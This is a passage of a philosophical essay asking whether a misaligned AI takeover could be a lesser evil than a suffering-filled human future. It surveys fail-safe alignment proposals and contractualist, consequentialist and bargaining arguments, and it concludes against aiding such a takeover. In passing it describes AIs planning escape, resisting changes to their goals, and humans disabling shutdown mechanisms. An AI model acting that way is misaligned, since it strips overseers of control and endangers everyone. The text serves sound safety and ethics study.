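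Yudkowsky prefers a more thorough solution for early AIs, never giving them a full description of human values. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators hadn't approved. If people had to label bad outcomes for it, they would give the same label to death and to fates worse than death. In the earlier example, an AI that scored both paperclips and torment at −1 would have no particular reason to choose torment if its sign flipped, though the flip could still lead it to kill everyone. Yudkowsky accepts this danger because he thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small change away from one that could destroy it. Fates worse than death are a much narrower set of outcomes, so he thinks designers can stay well away from them.

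This advice is hard to apply to current AI systems. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including detailed accounts of torture, and Vetter and colleagues found traces of fictional villains inside them. Developers could still keep detailed descriptions of the worst outcomes out of the rewards they use; the 2019 team had unwittingly included them. The drawback of keeping an AI ignorant is that if it couldn't distinguish torment from death, it couldn't make a special effort to prevent torment, and would have to rely on its operators to forbid whatever might cause it.

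### Failing without creating suffering

Gloor assumes that some attempts at alignment will fail and asks how to make the failures less terrible, which he calls a fail-safe approach. Reaching a utopia requires the right people to choose the right values, describe them correctly and get an AI to adopt them, all without a serious mistake. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier, because it doesn't require reaching one particular future.

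One of his proposals is to give an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal, which it would switch to if its main goal failed certain safety checks. An AI that was supposed to fill the galaxy with happy minds might, for example, fall back on maintaining a few machines and creating no minds. Designers with different values would have to agree on the checks and make sure that the AI switched goals only when it should. A damaged AI might also pass a check that it should fail.

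Another proposal is for researchers to test early systems with dummy goals. A dummy goal would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress with, but fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became powerful. A team that saw no danger would be harder to persuade to take such precautions than one already worried about near misses.

Gloor suggests that an AI with the modest goal of protecting a single paperclip could be more dangerous than one that tries to make as many as possible. Suppose that each controls 100 units of resources. The maximiser would turn nearly all of them into paperclips, so it might use only 1 unit for research and simulations. The protector needs almost nothing for its paperclip and could use 99 units to investigate remote threats to it, perhaps by simulating creatures that suffer. In 2016 Gloor feared that AIs built by reinforcement learning might behave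 like the protector, because they could secure the maximum reward with few resources and have the rest left over. He concedes that protectors might be easier to bargain with.

Gloor also suggests doing alignment research in a different order, starting with the problems that would cause the worst near misses if left unsolved. Researchers would compare ways of giving an AI its values by how bad the outcome would be if each failed at its weakest point. His organisation, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, had at first concentrated on whether AI safety work as a whole helps reduce suffering. He came to think this question less important, because "AI safety" covers too many different things. For example, teaching an AI every detail of what humans dread and designing a reliable backup goal are both alignment research, but they could change the risk of a near miss in opposite directions.

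## Reasons not to act on the argument if its premises hold

Suppose the pessimist is right that a human-led future (H) is worth −1 and a future run by a misaligned AI (M) is worth −0.8. M is then the lesser evil, but to conclude that we may accept it, the pessimist still needs premise 3, that we may accept whichever outcome is better.

Premise 3 assumes a close connection between how good outcomes are and which choices are right. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, grants this connection "for the moment" and points out that someone who thinks extinction is the better outcome would then have to call it obligatory, and call choosing to survive wrong, even if all the people who would have lived would have been happy. By the same reasoning, anyone who relies on this connection to argue that we *may* accept M must also say that everybody working to prevent an AI takeover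 is acting wrongly, which is much harder to believe.

### Welcoming, allowing and causing

To "accept" an outcome can mean to feel relieved by it, to not prevent it, or to cause it. If an old man is dying in great pain and has asked for every possible treatment, his daughter wrongs nobody by feeling relieved when he dies. A doctor in another country who never treated him has done nothing wrong either, but his own doctor would wrong him by withholding the treatment he asked for. Smothering him would be murder, even if the extra weeks would have been bad for him.

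A pessimist who heard that an AI takeover was certain might likewise feel some relief that H would never happen. The feeling might be callous or mistaken, but it doesn't harm anyone.

Declining to prevent a takeover is usually permissible too, because most people don't work on AI safety and have no duty to. A pessimist can give to a malaria charity instead. But if a tester at an AI company finds signs that a model is planning to escape and keeps quiet, that silence is close to helping the AI, because other people are relying on the tester to speak up. Disabling a shutdown mechanism or knowingly releasing a dangerous system would count as causing the takeover.

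Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so they give these differences no weight in themselves. Non-consequentialists can agree that M is the better outcome to hope for and still think it would be wrong to bring it about.

### Killing-extinction and dying-extinction

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that it would be better if humanity became extinct "as a result of there being no new people", which he calls a dying-extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes him as preferring a world with no more people "and indeed no more conscious life". But Benatar rejects a killing-extinction, even though it would also leave a world without people.

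Part of Benatar's reason is that death is bad for people who already exist. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be*, examines two explanations he gives for this: death deprives people of the good things in life, and it annihilates them. The second explanation matters if the future is bleak, because someone whose remaining years would contain more bad than good might lose nothing overall by missing them, but would still be annihilated. Leak treats as unresolved whether these explanations stop Benatar's view from implying that death is better than going on living.

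Weighing the harm of death against the harm of birth can't rule out killing in every case. Suppose that killing eight billion people would prevent 800 billion births, each of which Benatar would count as a serious harm. If we only added up the harms, the killing would be the less harmful option unless each death was at least 100 times as bad as each birth. To reject the killing anyway, we have to accept that people have rights that nobody may override to reduce the total harm.

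A dying-extinction, in which people stop having children, needn't violate those rights if everyone makes that choice for themselves. But nobody can consent to being killed on someone else's behalf. If 99% of the world voted for a painless end, 80 million people would still be killed against their will, and a misaligned AI wouldn't ask for anyone's consent.

Most people who think extinction would be better still oppose harming existing people to bring it about. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", asks people to stop having children and opposes any method that causes suffering or cuts lives short. Benatar thinks it is wrong to have children, but he allows that creating a few more people so that the population shrinks gradually could be justified, because the last generation might otherwise be so miserable.

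In a work in progress, Knutsson sets aside killing and forced sterilisation, but notes that childlessness on the scale needed for extinction may be unrealistic. Childlessness is the method pro-extinctionists can defend, but like Shiller's gentle replacement, it would probably fail.

Häyry tries to build a similar restraint into negative utilitarianism. The abstract of his article, reproduced in the forum post *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*, lists a need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed" alongside the need not to suffer. If meeting some beings' needs would frustrate those of others, his theory defers judgment until a fuller ethical analysis is done. An AI takeover would be such a case because it would override the autonomy of nearly everyone alive. Deferring judgment is weaker than forbidding the act, but it means a pessimist can't conclude that the act is permissible just because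 it would reduce suffering.

### What people could reasonably reject

Contractualists explain why an act is wrong without comparing total benefits and harms. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong, roughly, if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. He compares the strength of individual people's objections, so small benefits to a billion people don't add up to one large objection.

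Finneron-Burns, whose view of humanity includes reason, culture and flourishing, applies this theory to extinction. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would disappear, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can count only the last two, because people who never exist can't object to anything and civilisation isn't a person. On her view, extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result.

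Under contractualism, an AI takeover would be wrong whatever the far future was like, because the people it killed could reject a principle that allowed it. Contractualism therefore suits someone who expects H to be bad but still thinks mass killing is wrong.

The pessimist can reply that if humanity survives, some future people will live in torment, and since they will exist, they should be able to object too. A lifetime of torture arguably grounds a stronger objection than a painless death. That seems right, and it might count in favour of an empty future. But M would also contain tormented beings, and their objections would be just as strong. If we compare objections one at a time, those of the victims in H and M roughly cancel out, and the people alive today still object to being killed. The reply works only if the worst lives in H would be worse than the worst lives in M, which doesn't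 follow from the premises.

A critic of contractualism could also argue that possible people have a claim to be born. This would create further objections to extinction, at least on behalf of those whose lives would be good.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists can't appeal to rights or reasonable rejection as basic principles, but they can argue that killing everyone would almost never have the best results. Many utilitarians already argue this way about smaller cases, such as a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five, or a sheriff who could frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. They reply that such acts would do more harm than good in real life, or that people get better results by following firm rules against killing.

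In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) looks at how these replies apply to killing everyone. His warning that AI could multiply suffering gives no reason against acting here, since we have granted that M is better than H on average. But an attempt to bring about M could still fail and leave H worse than before.

Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of success, which would improve the outcome by 0.2. If it fails, the public turns against anyone who talks about reducing suffering, and H falls from −1 to −1.05. The expected change is

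0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.02 − 0.045 = −0.025.

So the pessimist would do better not to try, even though M is better than H. If the chance of success were 30%, the result would be +0.025, and by the same reasoning it would be better to try.

A rule against killing seems more reliable than this kind of calculation. People can often sense when someone is prepared to do terrible things, so a person who wouldn't do them will find it easier to win trust and get things done. Knutsson doubts that this answer is satisfactory. The best character may vary from person to person, and it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be willing to kill everyone in special circumstances. One would also expect a consequentialist to set the rule aside and calculate when the stakes are this high. And even if following the rule is always wise, consequentialism still implies that killing everyone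 would be right whenever it had the best results.

The reply therefore gives nearly every pessimist a strong practical reason not to help an AI take over. Most people believe that helping would be wrong even if the calculation favored it, and the reply doesn't explain why.

### Uncertainty about morality

A pessimist might be wrong about ethics as well as about the future. Suppose someone is 60% confident in a view on which M is 1 unit better than H, and 40% confident in a view on which M is 10 units worse, because it destroys a civilisation worth having. Weighting each view by its probability gives

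0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

This person should oppose M while believing that the bleak view is probably correct.

Other numbers would favour M. If M were 10 units better on the bleak view and only 1 unit worse on the other view, the result would be +5.6. There is no agreed way to compare the stakes of different moral theories, and someone who thinks extreme suffering outweighs everything else will say that the bleak view has far more at stake.

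Another approach is to look for actions that most plausible views support. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide uses this approach to argue for reducing suffering risks, since moral views agree much more about preventing severe suffering than about what is positively good. It adds that the approach arguably favours making future lives better over making them more numerous. Helping an AI take over fails this test badly, because it is wrong according to rights theories, contractualism, most ordinary morality and any utilitarian who expects M to be worse. Most plausible views would support working to make H less cruel, an option the pessimist's argument obscures by presenting H and M as the only choices.

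Some people respond to deep uncertainty by choosing the action with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. Bostrom rejected it because extinction might happen whatever we do, in which case under maximin we should enjoy ourselves as if extinction were imminent. Sotala and Gloor reply that extinction isn't the worst case, so following the rule would mean trying to avoid the worst suffering.

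Maximin can favour H even when M has the better average. Suppose H has an equal chance of being worth −0.5 or −1.5, while M has a 99.2% chance of being worth zero and a 0.8% chance of being worth −100. The averages are −1 and −0.8, as before, but the worst case is −1.5 under H and −100 under M. If H could also reach −100, maximin would not favour either. It is also a very extreme rule, since it would favour H in the original example even if the chance of −100 under M were one in a trillion.

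### Keeping the choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If people survive and later find that their future will be terrible, they might be able to stop, but nobody could reverse human extinction.

Suppose that H is equally likely to turn out at +10 or −12, for an average of −1. If people found out which future they were heading for and could end the bad one at zero, the expected value would be

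0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5.

H can beat M even if they are much less reliable than that. If s is the chance that they would stop in the bad case, the value of H is 5 − 6(1 − s), which is higher than M's −0.8 whenever s is above one in thirty.

The option value argument for H may count the same thing twice. If the pessimist reached −1 by estimating what future people would really do, including whether they would change course, then that figure already includes the option value. The argument works only against pessimists whose estimates left out the possibility that people would learn.

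Tomasik objects that the argument assumes future people will do the right thing. He expects them to do the wrong thing much of the time, because people generally want to promote life and consciousness, and values focused on suffering tend to lose out. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, since many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

People might even use the option the wrong way round. Suppose they would stop a bad future only 5% of the time, and would mistakenly stop a good one 10% of the time. The value of H would be

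0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.95 × (−12) = 4.5 − 5.7 = −1.2,

which is worse than if they had no option at all.

Tomasik's objection is a good reason not to rely much on option value, but he doesn't dismiss it. He thinks waiting and learning more would plausibly benefit others enough that they could compensate people who care mainly about suffering, and that actual concessions might leave nobody worse off. He also imagines an ideal process in which people consider every moral argument and can even experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions to judge how bad it is. He doubts this will happen, since whoever is best at seizing power may ignore everyone else. He concludes that suffering reducers should try to make the future more reflective and tolerant.

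A misaligned AI would probably leave people no such option. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide explains that an AI judges its plans by its present goals, so it will usually try to stop anyone from changing those goals. If it had enough power to succeed, its goals could shape the world for a very long time. People who survived under its rule might discover that its workers were in agony and be unable to help them. The AI could conceivably let people advise it, or come to care about the workers by itself, but nobody could count on either if its makers had failed to give it the goals they intended.

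The guide makes this point for a different purpose, which is to answer William MacAskill's argument that option value favours preventing extinction. It replies that futures with vast suffering also tend to be ones in which human values have lost control, so option value is a reason to prevent those futures too. It also warns that people could lose the option without any AI taking over. If they settled distant stars before thinking carefully about morality, the distances might make it very hard for their civilisations to act together afterwards.

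People could hand control to an AI later if they decided this was best, but they probably couldn't take it back. A pessimist who thinks M is slightly better therefore has a reason to wait. If M's advantage of 0.2 were spread evenly over a million years, waiting a century would reduce that advantage by only 0.00002. The loss would be much larger if H were about to become permanent, for instance because people had built an aligned AI that would never let them give up control.

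### Trading with people who want a large future

Tomasik expects space colonisation to increase suffering, but he doesn't want suffering reducers to fight it. He thinks somebody will develop the technology anyway, and that whoever does will have most of the power. Suffering reducers can offer not to oppose colonisation in return for safeguards, rather than gamble on a tiny chance of stopping it entirely.

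Let 100 be the amount of suffering that colonisation would cause without safeguards, and let 100 also be its value to the people who want it, whom we can call expansionists. If suffering reducers campaign against it, they have a 2% chance of preventing it. Safeguards would cut the suffering by 30% and cost the expansionists 1% of what they value. The table shows the expected results:

| | Expansionists adopt safeguards | Expansionists adopt none |
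|---|---|---|
| Reducers stand aside | Suffering 70; value to expansionists 99 | Suffering 100; value to expansionists 100 |
| Reducers campaign | Suffering 68.6; value to expansionists 97 | Suffering 98; value to expansionists 98 |

If both sides fight for everything they want, the result is 98 units of suffering and a value of 98. A deal reduces suffering to 70 units and raises the value to 99. Both sides gain because the safeguards matter a great deal to one side and require the other to give up very little.

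The deal also affects the choice between H and M. For someone who counts only suffering, a 30% cut would raise H from −1 to −0.7, which is better than M's −0.8. Premise 2 therefore holds only for a future without safeguards.

Smaller deals are possible now. If one group spends a million dollars lobbying for space exploration and another spends a million lobbying against it, their efforts may cancel out. Tomasik suggests that opponents like these could instead give the money to a project they both support.

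Sotala and Gloor recommend a similar approach to people who disagree about whether extinction or vast suffering is worse. Both groups would do better to concentrate on measures that lower at least one of these risks without raising the other, because measures that lower one but raise the other would set the groups against each other. Preventing an AI arms race is a plausible example, since developers in a race have less time to make their systems safe and more reason to distrust one another.

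A small movement can't expect this kind of bargaining to win large concessions from people who don't care about its aims. In the table, the expansionists gain by agreeing only because the campaign has a 2% chance of ruining their plans. If that chance were 0.1%, they would lose more by adopting the safeguards than by ignoring the campaign. But most people already care about preventing suffering, so they might adopt safeguards that require little sacrifice, even without much pressure.

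### If the other side gives nothing

The table shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. If the reducers stand aside and the expansionists break their promise, suffering rises to 100, more than if the reducers had campaigned.

But by standing aside, they risk only 2 units of suffering for the chance to prevent 28. If the expansionists would keep the deal with probability p, and would adopt no safeguards if faced with a campaign, standing aside leads to an expected 100 − 30p units of suffering. This is less than the 98 expected from campaigning whenever p is above 1/15.

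People who care about the future deal with one another repeatedly, over what to fund and which policies to support. Tomasik points to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which strategies played the prisoner's dilemma many times. The most successful strategies were "nice", meaning they were never the first to stop cooperating. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't be the first to turn against people who want to colonise space. If those people show no interest in reducing suffering, he thinks suffering reducers should be "provocable" and stop cooperating until the other side begins to take their concerns seriously.

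This would mean going back to campaigning against colonisation, not helping an AI take over. A takeover would harm billions of people who had never been part of any deal, and it couldn't get the other side to resume negotiations because nobody would be left to bargain with. For the same reason, a promise to adopt safeguards after colonisation has begun is worth much less than safeguards put in place beforehand, while others can still object.

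Tomasik also worries that acting on the argument could give suffering reducers a bad reputation. He notes that Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo and that people use the Unabomber to smear critics of technology. If "suffering reducer" became a term of abuse, people who already wanted to prevent suffering might stop listening. He thinks cooperation is arguably the only option that does more good than harm for people with his aims.

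Knutsson describes a stranger reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the other side's response. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many distant agents who reason much as we do but want different things. A person who decides to kill everyone for the sake of their own values gains some evidence that those agents will be equally ruthless. On some theories of rational choice, this evidence should count against the decision even though the person can't influence the agents. The evidence from one decision is weak, but it could apply to an enormous number of agents. The argument gives no reason for restraint to anyone who thinks that only the effects of a choice matter, and it leaves open what the distant agents would actually do to one another.

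### What suffering-focused researchers recommend

Sotala and Gloor first recommend general alignment research, because most people don't want vast suffering and an AI that shared their values should try to prevent it. They also recommend fail-safe designs and research into what suffering is and which systems can suffer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, whose latest references are from 2023, expresses less confidence in alignment. An AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without much concern for its welfare, and better control over AI could help a cruel dictator. For these reasons, and because of the danger of near misses, the guide concludes that alignment research probably isn't a robust way to reduce suffering risks. It recommends instead research on how to stop powerful AIs from getting into destructive conflicts, which is a focus of both the Center and the Cooperative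 AI Foundation. It also suggests that AI laboratories protect their systems from hackers and set up internal checks to keep malevolent people from gaining control of a powerful AI.

According to the guide, the Center for Reducing Suffering develops suffering-focused ethics and studies how political systems could encourage compromise. The guide suggests that donors who want to reduce suffering risks support both Centers. But it warns against promoting suffering-focused ethics carelessly, since people who try to minimise suffering by acting on a crude model of the world may do a lot of damage.

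Work from 2026 still reflects these priorities. Oesterheld and colleagues experimented with surrogate goals, and Jonathan Leighton and his co-author called for responsible human control of AI. Leighton and his co-author count a "benevolent" AI that eliminates all sentient life among the dangers, though one might expect a strict negative utilitarian to welcome that outcome.

None of these researchers recommends letting a misaligned AI take over. They disagree about how much alignment research helps, and several expect a human-led future to contain terrible suffering, but they propose only ways to make that future, or the AIs in it, less dangerous.
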